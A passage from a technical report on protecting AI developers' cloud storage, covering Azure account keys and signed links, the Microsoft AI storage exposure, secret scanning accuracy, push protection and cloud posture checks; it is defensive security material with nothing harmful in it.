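1. Assign the rule in audit mode to list the storage accounts that still accept keys.
2. Move their programs and users to Entra ID or user delegation links.
3. Turn off keys on each storage account.
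4. Switch the rule to deny mode.

Without deny mode, anyone with permission to change a storage account's properties could turn keys back on. Like the rule against anonymous access, deny mode doesn't change existing storage accounts, so administrators still have to complete the third step. The switch to deny mode can take up to 30 minutes.

### What the setting would have done to the Microsoft link

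The setting wasn't generally available when the researchers first published their link. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* (2021) announced it on 7 May 2021, about ten months later and five months before the team extended the link's expiry to 2051.

If Microsoft had disabled account keys on this storage account that May, the published link would have failed immediately. Readers trying to download the models would have seen an error and probably complained, alerting the team to a problem with its method. In October, the team could still have signed a link lasting until 2051, but Azure would have refused every request that used it.

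The team could have switched to a user delegation SAS, which was already available and would have given access only to the storage container that held the models. That link would have expired within a week, though, and the repository offered its download link for nearly three years, so someone would have had to replace it about 150 times. A small web service could have created a new link for each visitor, but that is a lot of work for a research team that wants to give away some files.

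Making the models' bucket public would have been simpler and much safer than sharing the signed link. Anonymous access on Azure is read-only and applies to one bucket, so strangers could not have changed the models or read the backups in other buckets. A strict public-access block would also have stopped the team from making the bucket public, unless it had a separate storage account for public files. Disabling account keys would have prevented the exposure through the link, but the researchers would have needed another approved way to publish.

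### Restricting who can read the keys

An organization that cannot yet disable account keys can reduce the number of people who can get them. Some of Azure's standard roles include access to the keys where few administrators would expect it. Microsoft's *Use the Azure Storage resource provider to access management resources* lists Owner, Contributor, Storage Account Contributor and Virtual Machine Contributor as roles with this access. Virtual Machine Contributor is meant for people who manage virtual machines and does not let them manage the storage account, but they can use the account's key to read and change all its data. A User Access Administrator can't read the keys directly but can assign themselves a role that can.

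Microsoft's *Best practices regarding Azure Storage keys, Azure Functions* (2023) recommends narrower roles, such as Storage Blob Data Reader, for people who only need to read files. These roles do not give access to keys. Azure's Activity Log, which records management operations, can help administrators see who has fetched a key, but it won't show what they did with it. Someone who fetches a key once can use it to sign any number of links.

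A read-only lock on the storage account stops anyone from fetching its keys. Microsoft warns that people who already have a key can keep using it, and that the lock doesn't protect the files from deletion. Wiz recommends blocking access to the keys and then replacing them, which invalidates the old keys and every link signed with them. Microsoft's *Storage Accounts* also describes a management operation that returns a signed account SAS. Permission to use this operation should be checked too, because someone who has it could create a link without seeing the key.

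### Making links easier to cancel and quicker to expire

A stored access policy lets the owner cancel a service SAS without replacing the account key. The owner saves the policy on the bucket, and the link refers to it. Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy* says the owner can later change the start time, expiry or permissions, or revoke the link. One policy can govern a group of links, so a team could give each outside partner its own policy and cut off one partner's access without affecting the others.

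Stored access policies work only with a service SAS, according to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*. A service SAS needs the account key, so disabling keys also removes the only long-lived links that an owner can cancel without disrupting other access. Wiz recommends these links for sharing with outsiders, and user delegation links for short-term sharing. Disabling keys is still the better choice for most storage. An organization that needs long-lived links could keep keys enabled on a storage account that holds nothing private.

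A SAS expiry policy sets the longest period a link may remain valid. In an older version, the limit was only a recommendation. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* now describes two modes. In "Log" mode, the default, Azure allows requests that use a link exceeding the limit and records them if logging is on. In "Block" mode, it refuses them. Azure calculates how long a link is valid by subtracting its start time from its expiry time, so a link with no start time also violates the policy.

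With a seven-day limit in Block mode, Azure would have refused Microsoft's 30-year link from the first day. In Log mode, the downloads would have continued, and someone would have had to read the logs to notice the link.

The policy has some gaps:

- Block mode does not cover a service SAS that uses a stored access policy, or user delegation links used through one of Azure's interfaces for big-data software.
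- Azure File Sync, which copies files between offices and Azure, stops working if the limit is under three days.
- On some older storage accounts, the owner has to replace both keys before setting a limit, which cancels existing links and can interrupt programs.
- The limit applies to links and not to the account key, so a thief who has the key can simply sign another link when the first one expires.

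A link's creator can also restrict it to certain IP addresses. This works for a partner with a fixed address but fails for a program running in the same Azure region as the storage, because its requests use private addresses. Training jobs often run in the same region as their data, so AI developers may be unable to use this option for their own machines.

### What stops working without keys

A program with an account key in its settings fails as soon as the account's owner turns keys off. Some of Azure's own services also depend on keys. Azure's web portal uses them by default to open Azure Files, a service for shared folders, so staff may lose access to those folders. Microsoft suggests giving users the right roles before turning keys off, moving the shared folders to another storage account, or leaving keys on for accounts that hold shared folders. Cloud Shell, a command line in the browser,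 keeps its users' files in a shared folder and loses access to them if the folder's storage account has keys turned off.

Machine-learning workspaces need more preparation. According to Microsoft's documentation, an Azure Machine Learning workspace uses an account key for its default storage, and hubs in Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI applications, have the same default.

Administrators can choose identity-based access when they create an Azure Machine Learning workspace. To switch an existing workspace, they change its setting, give each user a suitable role on the storage account, and then turn off the account's keys. When a data scientist browses files or runs a notebook, Azure checks that person's permissions. For training jobs, it can check a managed identity, which Azure gives to a program so that nobody has to store a password for it.

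Some features stop working after the switch, and others need extra setup. Microsoft says that packaging a model for deployment has known problems and is not supported. A compute instance, the cloud machine on which a data scientist runs notebooks, cannot reach the storage with the managed identity that Azure automatically creates for it, so an administrator has to create a separate one. Some features, such as running a job in parallel, need additional roles. Switching back to keys takes one setting, so a team that hits one of these problems just before a deadline will be tempted to do it. Azure Policy in deny mode would stop the team from turning keys back on in the storage account.

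Many people can still share data under identity-based access. The roles Microsoft recommends for data scientists, including the read-only role for stored files, also let them create user delegation links. Each link lasts up to seven days and can cover any bucket its creator can read. Copying 38 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half days, so a leaked seven-day link could still expose a very large dataset. The owner could at least trace the link to its creator and cancel it without replacing an account key.

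### AWS and Google Cloud

AWS has no equivalent of an Azure account key that opens a whole storage account. Its long-lived keys belong to individual users, and each key grants only that user's permissions. An AWS presigned URL has the permissions of whoever signed it and lasts at most seven days. If the signer used temporary credentials, the link stops working when they expire, even if its stated expiry is later.

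On AWS, a bucket's owner can impose a shorter limit with the bucket policy condition s3:signatureAge, which can be used to reject requests whose signatures are older than a set number of milliseconds. With a limit of 600,000, a presigned URL stops working ten minutes after signing, even if the signer asked for a week. Another condition, s3:authType, can be used to block presigned URLs completely.

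URLs signed with Google Cloud's current method also expire after at most seven days. The signer is usually a service account, which is an identity for a program. A service account can have a long-lived key, stored as a file that a developer can download and lose.

AWS and Google Cloud both let an organization stop people from creating long-lived keys. For AWS, Datadog recommends a service control policy that blocks the action "iam:CreateAccessKey". On Google Cloud, administrators can turn on a constraint that blocks new service account keys. Tafani-Dereeper advises attaching an identity to each program, so that the cloud provider gives the program short-lived credentials.

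These blocks apply to new keys, so an organization still has to find and remove its old ones. Datadog's figures suggest many organizations have not done so. From 2023 to 2026, the share of AWS users with a key more than three years old rose from 20% to 30%, and the share of Google Cloud service accounts with one that old rose from about 17% to 29%. On Azure, the share of Entra ID applications with old keys fell from about 17% in 2024 to about 13% in 2026, but those are not storage account keys.

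Datadog's 2026 edition does not include the number of Azure storage accounts with keys disabled. It reports that 97% of organizations using Azure's Foundry resources for AI leave the automatically created keys in place. Those keys give access to AI models rather than stored files, so the comparison is loose, but Azure storage accounts also accept keys by default.

### Network perimeters

Even careful organizations lose keys. Datadog describes Shai-Hulud, a family of malicious programs that spreads through software packages and collects cloud credentials from the computers it reaches. Datadog cites an analysis by the security company GitGuardian that found hundreds of cloud credentials in the data leaked by one of its campaigns. A network perimeter can still protect the files after a credential leaks, because it makes the storage service check where a request comes from as well as which credential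 it carries.

Suppose a researcher at a company that uses AWS publishes a notebook containing an access key, and a stranger copies it and asks for a checkpoint:

1. S3 checks the signature on the request, which is valid because the key is real.
2. It finds that the researcher has permission to read the checkpoint.
3. It reads the bucket's policy, which refuses requests from outside the company's private network.
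4. It refuses the request, because the stranger is using a computer at home.

The company still has to replace the key, but the stranger cannot use it to download the checkpoint from home. The same rule keeps the stranger from using a leaked presigned URL, because S3 checks which network the request comes from, whoever signed the link. Azure can limit a storage account to chosen networks, and Google Cloud offers a similar feature, VPC Service Controls.

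Tafani-Dereeper suggests two further rules for AWS. One lets a program's credentials work only from the program's own network, so an attacker who steals them can't use them elsewhere. The other lets machines in a particular network write only to storage in the company's own AWS account, which makes it harder for an attacker who controls one of those machines to copy data to their own bucket.

Adoption is growing. Datadog found that 55% of organizations used some form of perimeter on AWS in 2026, up from 40% in 2025:

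| Where organizations set the rule | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Policies on private network connections | 13% | 19% |
| Service control policies | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Resource control policies | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Any of these | 40% | 55% |

The headline figure probably overstates protection against leaked keys. Datadog counts an organization if at least one of its policies contains any condition on a list, so a company with a rule on one bucket out of thousands is included. Some of the listed conditions check only which organization an identity belongs to. These block outsiders using their own AWS accounts, but not outsiders using an employee's stolen key. Part of the increase may also come from three newer conditions that Datadog included in the 2026 count.

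Perimeters don't help when the attacker is already inside the approved network. If the Shai-Hulud worm runs on a training machine, its requests come from the same place as the researcher's. Perimeters must also allow access for everyone with a legitimate reason to connect, including contractors and training clusters at other cloud providers, and each exception adds places where a stolen key will work.

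A perimeter also could not have protected the Microsoft storage account while it served the public download page. Azure's network rules cover the whole account, so a rule that blocked strangers from the backups would also have blocked them from downloading the models in the same account.

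## Scanning for leaked storage keys and links

A network perimeter limits what a stranger can do with a leaked credential, but the credential remains exposed. Secret scanning searches code, notebooks, logs and datasets for leaked keys and links so that their owners can revoke them. Some scanners can also block a key before it reaches a shared repository.

An account key is always secret, so any copy in a public file is a leak. A signed link is harder to judge, because someone may have put it on a web page so that strangers could use it.

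### From a file to a cancelled key

Suppose a researcher pastes an Azure account key into a notebook and saves the notebook to a code repository. A scanner might handle it like this:

1. It reads the new commit, which is the set of changes the researcher saved.
2. It searches the text for strings shaped like a known type of credential.
3. It picks out the parts, in this case the key and the name of the storage account.
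4. It tests whether the key still works.
5. It blocks the upload or alerts someone.
6. A person or a program replaces the key.

A scan of a repository's current files misses keys that remain in its history, as well as keys leaked outside it. GitGuardian, which sells a scanner, reports that about 28% of incidents begin entirely outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of apps on model-sharing sites, found 3,418 different leaked tokens in 4,846 apps. Some were in logs and others were in container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. An official app from Replicate, a service for running models, had a Hugging Face token in its image, and the same token was in the images of 76 other apps.

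Scanners that search for patterns can miss a credential because of a single character. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated fake credentials and placed each one in different surroundings, such as a web address or a list. Gitleaks, a widely used free scanner, missed six of the nine types it normally recognized, including AWS access keys, when certain characters followed them, such as a comma or an ampersand. Ampersands separate the fields in a web address, where credentials commonly leak. Mishra's own scanner missed keys for the email service SendGrid if they ended in a hyphen, as one in 64 does.

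Some credentials have two parts, such as the identifier and secret of an AWS access key, which are both needed to sign a request. In Mishra's test, the scanner TruffleHog reported no AWS identifiers that appeared alone, but found all of them when the secret was nearby. Requiring both parts avoids pointless alerts, though it could miss a pair that a developer has split between two files.

Testing a credential shows which leaks are urgent. A scanner can look up with Amazon which identity an AWS key belongs to, without opening any files. Signed links have no such lookup, so the tester has to send a request to the storage itself, which outsiders may not be allowed to do. Microsoft told Trend Micro that using a SAS token to access someone else's data breaks the rules of its bug bounty programme, but that researchers can report a suspicious token without trying it.

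A failed or missing test doesn't prove that a credential is harmless. GitGuardian found that teams prioritizing only confirmed credentials miss 46% of critical secrets, because many cannot be checked automatically.

### Judging a signed link by its terms

A SAS carries its terms in the address, so a scanner can judge much of the risk without using the link. This invented example would follow the address of a storage account, and its signature is not real:

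`sv=2022-11-02&ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rwdl&se=2046-12-01T00:00:00Z&spr=https&sig=INVENTED`

The table scores it on a simple invented scale, with more points for more danger.

| Field | Value | What the scanner learns | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| sv | 2022-11-02 | Which edition of Azure's rules applies | 0 |
| ss | b | This is an account SAS for Blob Storage, so it covers every bucket | 3 |
| srt | sco | It works on the account, its buckets and their objects | 1 |
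| sp | rwdl | Its holder can read, write, delete and list | 3 |
| st | (missing) | It has no delayed start | 0 |
| se | 1 December 2046 | It lasts for 20 years | 3 |
| sip | (missing) | It works from any internet address | 1 |
| spr | https | It requires an encrypted connection | 0 |
| sig | INVENTED | The signature, which the scanner can't check without the key | 0 |

The first link scores 11 in total. A link that let a partner read one file for a day would score 1, because it would work from any address. A scanner that raised an alert at 5 points would report the first link but not the second.

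The score does not account for what the files contain. A one-day link to a single file scores 1 even if the file holds the weights of an unreleased model. A scanner also needs information about the storage, such as whether the bucket holds private data. Links that use a stored access policy may show only the policy's name, and an outside scanner cannot look up the policy's terms.

### The alert that Microsoft dismissed

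Two scanning systems could have caught the link to Microsoft's AI storage, which gave full control of the storage account and was set to expire in 2051. One is run by GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. It checks public code changes for credentials and uses a rule supplied by Microsoft to find SAS links. According to Microsoft, the rule flagged links to sensitive content, such as virtual hard disks and private cryptographic keys. It may have missed the published link because that link was for downloading models.

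Microsoft also rescans the complete history of public repositories that belong to it or its affiliates. That system found the link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Microsoft doesn't say whether a person or a program made the mistake, or why. One plausible reason is that the link looked deliberate, since the team did want strangers to use it. A reviewer who asked only whether the team had meant to publish the link could reasonably have closed the alert. The problem was the link's reach, permissions and expiry, each of which would have received the maximum score on the scale above.

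After Wiz reported the exposure, Microsoft widened the GitHub rule to cover any SAS link that lasts too long or grants too much access, whatever it leads to. Microsoft also says it fixed the cause of the mistaken dismissal and confirmed that its historical scan now reports all over-provisioned links. It does not say how many dangerous links the new rule catches or how many false alarms it raises.

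### Why most alerts can be false

False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous links are rare. Suppose an organization has 1,000,000 signed links in its code and documents, of which 100 are dangerous. Its scanner catches 99% of the dangerous links and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Real alerts: 99% of 100 = 99
- False alerts: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- All alerts: 99 + 9,999 = 10,098
- Share that are real: 99 ÷ 10,098 = about 1%

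At five minutes each, the alerts would take about 840 hours to review, and 99% of them would be false alarms. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the results.

| Assumption | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Scanner catches every dangerous link | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of safe links | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
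| Scanner wrongly flags 0.01% of safe links | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 2,000 of the links are dangerous | 1,980 | 9,980 | 17% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate greatly reduces the reviewer's workload, while catching the last dangerous link barely changes it. There is good reason, then, to score a link's terms before raising an alert.

The last row uses a rate from a study of links, though not specifically storage links. *The Silent Spill* (2026) examined web addresses that had become public through web archives and sites that check suspicious links. It confirmed leaks in 0.2% of them, including 62 addresses that exposed authentication tokens with no expiry. Azure account keys are rarer still in public code, at 2.16 occurrences per million commits according to GitGuardian's *Microsoft Azure Storage Account Key*.

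GitHub met the same problem when it cleaned up its own alerts. It had more than 20,000 alerts across 15,000 repositories, but about 18,000 came from five repositories and were all for inactive secrets, such as fakes its engineers had made to test the scanner. The team found these quickly by sorting alerts by repository, type and age. Closing alerts in bulk is sensible in such a case, but a team that does it by repository should first check for real credentials among the fakes.

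### Blocking a credential before it is shared

Push protection checks code when a developer sends, or "pushes", it from their computer to a shared repository. If it detects a credential, it blocks the push. The developer can then remove the credential or override the block.

Blocking a push by mistake interrupts someone's work, so GitHub applies push protection, which launched with 69 patterns, only to credentials it can recognize reliably. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* explains that when a credential's format has changed, push protection covers only the most recent versions that GitHub can identify with confidence, because older formats are more likely to cause false positives. This could matter for Azure account keys, because Microsoft's *Secret scanning patterns*, which covers its Azure DevOps service, has separate rules for "identifiable" and "legacy" storage credentials.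 A team that hasn't replaced its key in years may have one in a format that GitHub's push protection doesn't cover.

Signed links get less protection than keys. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns*, a list for the edition of GitHub that organizations run on their own servers, treats storage credentials as follows:

| Credential | Raises an alert | Push protection |
|---|---|---|
| Azure storage account key | Yes | Yes |
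| Azure SAS | Yes | No |
| AWS access key and its secret | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud Storage access key and its secret | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud service account key | Yes | Yes |

Under these rules, GitHub would accept a link like Microsoft's and raise an alert afterwards. GitHub's main website has a separate list of 478 patterns and may treat signed links differently. An organization that needs to block dangerous links could add its own check of each link's terms on developers' computers.

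GitHub's push protection can let through even credentials it recognizes. Push protection for users, which covers pushes to public repositories on GitHub's website, is on by default. But if a developer overrides it, GitHub raises no alert unless the repository has its own push protection, which is off by default and requires GitHub Secret Protection. *About bypass requests for push protection* describes how organizations can have selected staff review requests to override a block. GitHub also doesn't block a credential that already has an alert in the same repository, so leaving the alert unresolved makes it easier to publish the key again. GitGuardian (2024), a competitor, adds that push protection can miss credentials in large pushes and does not scan old code.

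The best evidence on whether push protection works comes from another competitor, Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes the company's scan of 224 million public repositories collected for training AI models. In July 2026, the company tested the credentials it had found, and 543,699 still worked. It estimates that push protection roughly halves the rate at which recognized types of credential reach public code.

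However, push protection does not recognize 51.8% of the working credentials by default. For example, GitHub does not block Google API keys. Some of these keys are for maps and belong on public web pages, while others give paid access to AI models, and the two kinds look the same. Newer AI companies' keys also tend to get past push protection, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

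Truffle Security found more working credentials per million files in 2025 than in any earlier year, despite push protection. Part of that rise could come from the method, because the scan counted only credentials that still worked in July 2026, and owners have had longer to cancel the older ones.

### How accurate the scanners are

Tests of scanners usually report precision, the share of alerts that point to real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that the scanner finds. Most recent tests come from people who built one of the scanners in the comparison.

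*SecretSifter* (2026), a November paper by the developer of a scanner for live web traffic, acknowledges this problem. Its test secrets came from a single organization, and the developer had written several detection rules knowing what kinds of credentials that organization used. Nobody else can repeat the measurement because the test set contains real credentials.

The same scanner appears in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, a September 2026 paper that tested scanners on 194 credentials from the web code of 113 business applications. SecretSifter found 151 (78%), and Claude Opus, a general-purpose language model, found 166 (86%). A language model had helped assemble the list of correct answers, which may have favoured Claude. Even so, the result suggests that language models can find credentials that fixed patterns miss.

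In Mishra's September test of ten types of credential, Mishra's own scanner found all ten, Gitleaks found eight or nine depending on how realistic the fake credentials were, and TruffleHog found six. With so few types, none of the differences was statistically significant, and Mishra declined to rank the scanners. TruffleHog did better when several credentials appeared in one file, as they often do in practice. On real code from three outside projects, Mishra's scanner raised 10 alerts, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

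Older scanners were much worse at detecting database passwords. *AssetHarvester* (2024) reports that nine existing tools all had precision below 50% and recall below 41% on them, while the paper's tool reached 92% precision and 90% recall. GitHub's scanner found none because it had no patterns for database secrets at the time.

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023), the broadest and oldest independent comparison, tested nine tools on 818 public repositories containing 15,084 real secrets. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, at 75%, followed by Gitleaks at 46%. Gitleaks had the best recall, at 88%, followed by SpectralOps at 67% and TruffleHog at 52%. *AssetHarvester* reports that Gitleaks and TruffleHog were used to find candidate secrets for this dataset, which probably raised both tools' recall.

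In the study, GitHub's scanner was outside the top three for recall, so it found no more than about 52% of the secrets, while Gitleaks found 88%. GitHub now cites its 75% precision figure when promoting its paid product and adds that "it's not that GitHub is finding fewer secrets", which the study doesn't support. High precision suits push protection, where a false alarm stops someone's work, but an organization looking for every leaked storage key would need a second scanner with higher recall.

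None of these figures is specific to storage keys or signed links, so an AI developer can't use them to estimate how many dangerous links a scanner would miss. The developer could estimate this by planting harmless test links with different terms in its own repositories and counting how many the scanner reports.

### What scans of AI companies and datasets found

Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at 65% of the AI companies it examined. Wiz started with the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, and left out the few without a presence on GitHub. Wiz does not say how many remained.

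The search covered full repository histories, deleted copies of repositories, logs from automated jobs, and the personal repositories of employees and contributors. One company with a leak had no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub. The 65% is therefore a better measure of what a determined attacker could find than of how carefully companies guard their main repositories. Wiz sells cloud security products and has an interest in finding leaks that ordinary scanners miss.

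At one unnamed company, Wiz found a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz also found employees' keys to Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs, and these keys exposed the training data for many private models. The token and keys gave access to the same kinds of valuable files that leaked object storage keys can expose.

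Training datasets can contain leaked keys too. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) describes Truffle Security's scan of all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets. The scan found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread across 6,003 datasets. One was an AWS key in code that someone had pasted into a chatbot conversation. A research dataset had captured the conversation, and about 18 copies of it had appeared.

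Of the AWS keys in the datasets, 3,343 passed Amazon's identity check and 907 could list the buckets in their accounts. Those accounts held at least 185 terabytes. Truffle Security checked the settings of buckets in the largest accounts and confirmed that 51.7 terabytes were in buckets with public access blocked. That setting does not stop requests made with a valid key. The company responsibly looked only at bucket-level information and didn't try to list or open files, which leaves some doubt about how much of the data each key could read.

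AI-assisted coding may be increasing the number of leaked keys. GitGuardian found a leak rate of 3.2% in commits made with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, compared with 1.5% across all public GitHub commits. SecurityBrief reports GitGuardian's estimate that AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the general rate over 2025. These figures don't show that AI caused the difference, since people may use coding agents more often for new projects that connect to many outside services and so need more credentials. GitGuardian also points out that people still decide what to accept and push.

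GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly while AI-assisted coding spread quickly.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites GitGuardian's earlier count of 23.8 million secrets for 2024 and describes it as a vendor measurement that depends on which secrets the scanner recognizes and how it treats duplicates. Growth from that count to 28.65 million would be about 21%, not the 34% GitGuardian reported, so the company presumably recalculated the 2024 figure.

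### Leaked keys that nobody cancels

Finding a leaked key does little good unless its owner revokes it. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

Leaked AWS keys also often keep working after they are discovered. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 keys still worked when the company retested them in August 2026. All had worked when it first found them. Some had leaked only recently, which gave their owners little time to act. But AWS had already detected and restricted 929 of the working keys, and it had flagged 112 of those at least three years earlier.

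Many of these keys probably matter little. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle Security could see, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents, which suggests that many were abandoned experiments. But 768 of the working keys each gave full control of a company's AWS account.

Some owners try to fix a leak but leave the credential active. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* traced more than 22,000 verified secrets through the histories of GitLab and Bitbucket repositories. Most attempted fixes overwrote the file, deleted the repository or rewrote its history. Anyone who has already copied the credential can still use it after any of these changes. Deleting a file also doesn't remove copies from training datasets, many of which are repackaged snapshots of public code.

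Warnings about leaks often fail to reach anyone who will act. Almost half of Wiz's reports to AI companies didn't get through or received no reply. GitHub passes some leaked credentials to the companies that issued them but, according to Truffle Security, doesn't require those companies to cancel them. A developer can make warnings easier to receive and act on by publishing a security contact and deciding in advance who has authority to replace a key at short notice.

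Azure account keys are especially awkward to revoke because other programs and links may depend on them. GitGuardian offers a tool that can revoke a leaked account key automatically by replacing it. To use it, the organization must create another credential that can manage the storage account's keys, and that credential needs the same protection as the keys. Automatic replacement is safest where programs already sign in with identities and nothing else uses the account key, but then the organization could turn the key off instead.

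## Checking cloud settings continuously

Secret scanning searches text for leaked credentials, while cloud security posture management (CSPM) checks the storage those credentials open, including which buckets are public and which storage accounts still accept keys. CSPM can find old resources that a newer rule doesn't cover, such as an Azure storage account created before the company began refusing anonymous access. But it reports a bad setting only after someone has made it, so its value depends on how quickly it finds the mistake and people fix it.

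### From a list of resources to an alert

CSPM products differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

1. An administrator connects each cloud account and gives the product permission to read its settings.
2. The product uses the provider's programming interfaces to list the buckets, storage accounts, identities and other resources, along with their settings.
3. It compares the settings with a set of rules.
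4. It adds information about what each bucket holds and who can reach it.
5. It ranks the problems.
6. It alerts someone or changes the setting itself.

A rule for Azure might look like this in plain pseudocode:

```
for each storage account:
    keys_work = (AllowSharedKeyAccess is not "false")
    sensitive = (any bucket in the account holds sensitive data)
    if keys_work and sensitive:
        raise an alert
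```

The rule tests for "not false" because Azure accepts account keys unless someone has turned them off. A test for "true" would miss every storage account where nobody had set a value.

The condition about sensitive data reduces the number of alerts. The *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026), a study of 3,000 organizations by the security company Intruder, found storage account keys enabled in 66% of Azure accounts, so a rule that checked only for keys would raise alerts in about two-thirds of accounts.

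The same problem arises with public buckets, because most of them hold nothing private. Tenable (2025) reported that 9% of them held sensitive data. At that rate, a rule that flagged every public bucket at a company with 1,000 of them would raise 910 alerts about harmless buckets and 90 about sensitive ones. Tenable classed 97% of the sensitive data as restricted or confidential. The data came from cloud and business systems between October 2024 and March 2025, but Tenable didn't say in its announcement how many organizations or buckets it studied. It also sells cloud security products, so it benefits if customers worry about exposed data. The 9% is better as a rough guide than as an estimate for any particular developer.

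Products often disagree about how serious a problem is. Perez, St.Onge and Barringhaus (2025), of the cloud security company Tamnoon, found one firewall problem that two products rated "informational" and three others rated "critical". An AI developer that relies on the default ratings could therefore get a different list of urgent problems if it switched products.

Some products rank problems by working out what an attacker could reach through them. Google Cloud's *Security Health Analytics* describes simulated attack paths that give most findings a score. The score can help distinguish a public bucket of logos from one containing a password to the training cluster. Ranking can take time, though. Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center* says that "issues", which are separate from individual findings, can take about six hours to appear. A team that waits for them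 may lose much of the benefit of a fast check.

### What data classification and AI inventories inspect

Many vendors offer data classification software, which identifies the data that counts as "sensitive" under the rule above. It usually opens a sample of the files in a bucket and looks for patterns such as card numbers, names and passwords. This works for customer records or logs of users' conversations.

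It works less well for model weights, which contain no such patterns. The software has to rely on the file's name, format or size, or on a label someone has attached. It could easily treat a bucket of unreleased weights called "run-412" as harmless, so developers should label such buckets when they create them.

Classification also requires permission to read the files, but checking settings does not. If the product can read every private bucket, anyone who steals its credentials can too.

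An AI inventory lists the AI services, software and identities that an organization uses. There are more of these to find each year. According to Datadog, the share of organizations using cloud-hosted services to run AI models rose in the year to September 2026 from 17% to 23% on Google Cloud, from 13% to 21% on AWS and from 11% to 16% on Azure. Datadog also finds AI software by checking which code libraries a program depends on. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that 18% of organizations had AI identities with too much access.

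These checks can reveal that a forgotten AI service has permission to read a whole bucket of training data. They are less likely to find a checkpoint that a researcher copied to an ordinary bucket, because the provider lists the bucket as storage and nothing marks it as part of an AI system.

### Scheduled scans, event-driven checks and refusals

A scheduled scan checks settings at fixed intervals. An event-driven check runs when someone changes a setting. The three large providers offer both:

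| Service | After a change | Scheduled check |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Security Hub CSPM | Soon after the change, or up to 24 hours later with daily recording | Every 12 or 24 hours |
| Azure Policy | Result in about 15 minutes | Every 24 hours |
| Google Security Health Analytics | Within several minutes, for supported checks | Every 24 or 48 hours, depending on the plan |

The AWS times come from AWS's *Schedule for running security checks* and the Azure times from Microsoft's *Get compliance data of Azure resources*.

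Scheduled scans can miss short exposures. If a bucket is public from 10:00 to 16:00 and the scan runs at midnight, the scan finds nothing wrong, although a stranger had six hours to copy the files. Repeated mistakes can also go unnoticed. In an example from AWS, a team fixes an encryption setting and the finding changes to "resolved". If someone undoes the fix before the next scheduled check, the finding stays marked "resolved", and anyone who looks only at unresolved findings would miss the problem.

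Event-driven checks avoid most of this delay, and AWS says most of its checks run as soon as a configuration changes. These checks depend on a second service, AWS Config, to record the changes. Securosis' *Enable Whichever Version of Security Hub AWS is Supporting These Days* warns that AWS Config is expensive, so a developer whose training jobs constantly create and delete resources may be tempted to save money by recording changes only once a day. A check that would otherwise take minutes could then take up to a day.

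Developers that use several clouds may also get slower checks on some of them. Google's service can inspect AWS and Azure once an administrator connects them, but it runs event-driven checks only on Google Cloud. Google is replacing Security Health Analytics with Compliance Manager, and did not move the older service's public-bucket check into Compliance Manager's basic set of rules. Customers on the standard plan should confirm that the check is still on.

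CrowdStrike, another seller, has separate rules for settings and for behaviour. One rule reports any Azure storage account that accepts connections from every network, so it also finds old mistakes. Another reports when a user has just changed an account to allow this, which identifies the person who can explain the change.

All of these checks report bad settings that already exist. A policy in deny mode, like the Azure rules against anonymous access and account keys, blocks the change, so there is no period of exposure. An organization should therefore block any setting it never wants and use CSPM for older resources, exempted accounts and settings that are wrong only in some places.

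### How long a mistake stays open

The time for which a detected mistake leaves files exposed has three parts:

exposure window = time to detect + time to triage + time to fix

Triage means deciding whether the alert is real, how urgent it is and who should deal with it.

A mistake is equally likely to happen at any point between two daily scans, so the next scan comes 0 to 24 hours later, with a mean of 12. The example below uses Azure's 15 minutes for an event-driven check. It assumes that a prompt team takes four hours to triage the mistake and one hour to fix it, and that a slow team takes nine days to triage it and one day to fix it.

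| | Detect | Triage | Fix | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily scan, prompt team | 12 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour | 17 hours |
| Event-driven check, prompt team | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5¼ hours |
| Daily scan, slow team | 12 hours | 9 days | 1 day | 10½ days |
| Event-driven check, slow team | 15 minutes | 9 days | 1 day | About 10 days |

The event-driven check shortens the exposure window by 69% for the team that responds quickly and by less than 5% for the slow one. A company that takes days to respond would gain far more from deciding in advance who closes an exposed bucket than from buying a faster scanner.

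Even the team that responds promptly leaves files exposed long enough for a large theft. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a stranger who started copying as soon as the files became public could take about 7.7 terabytes in a 17-hour window, or 2.4 terabytes in a 5¼-hour window.

### How long alerts wait for a fix

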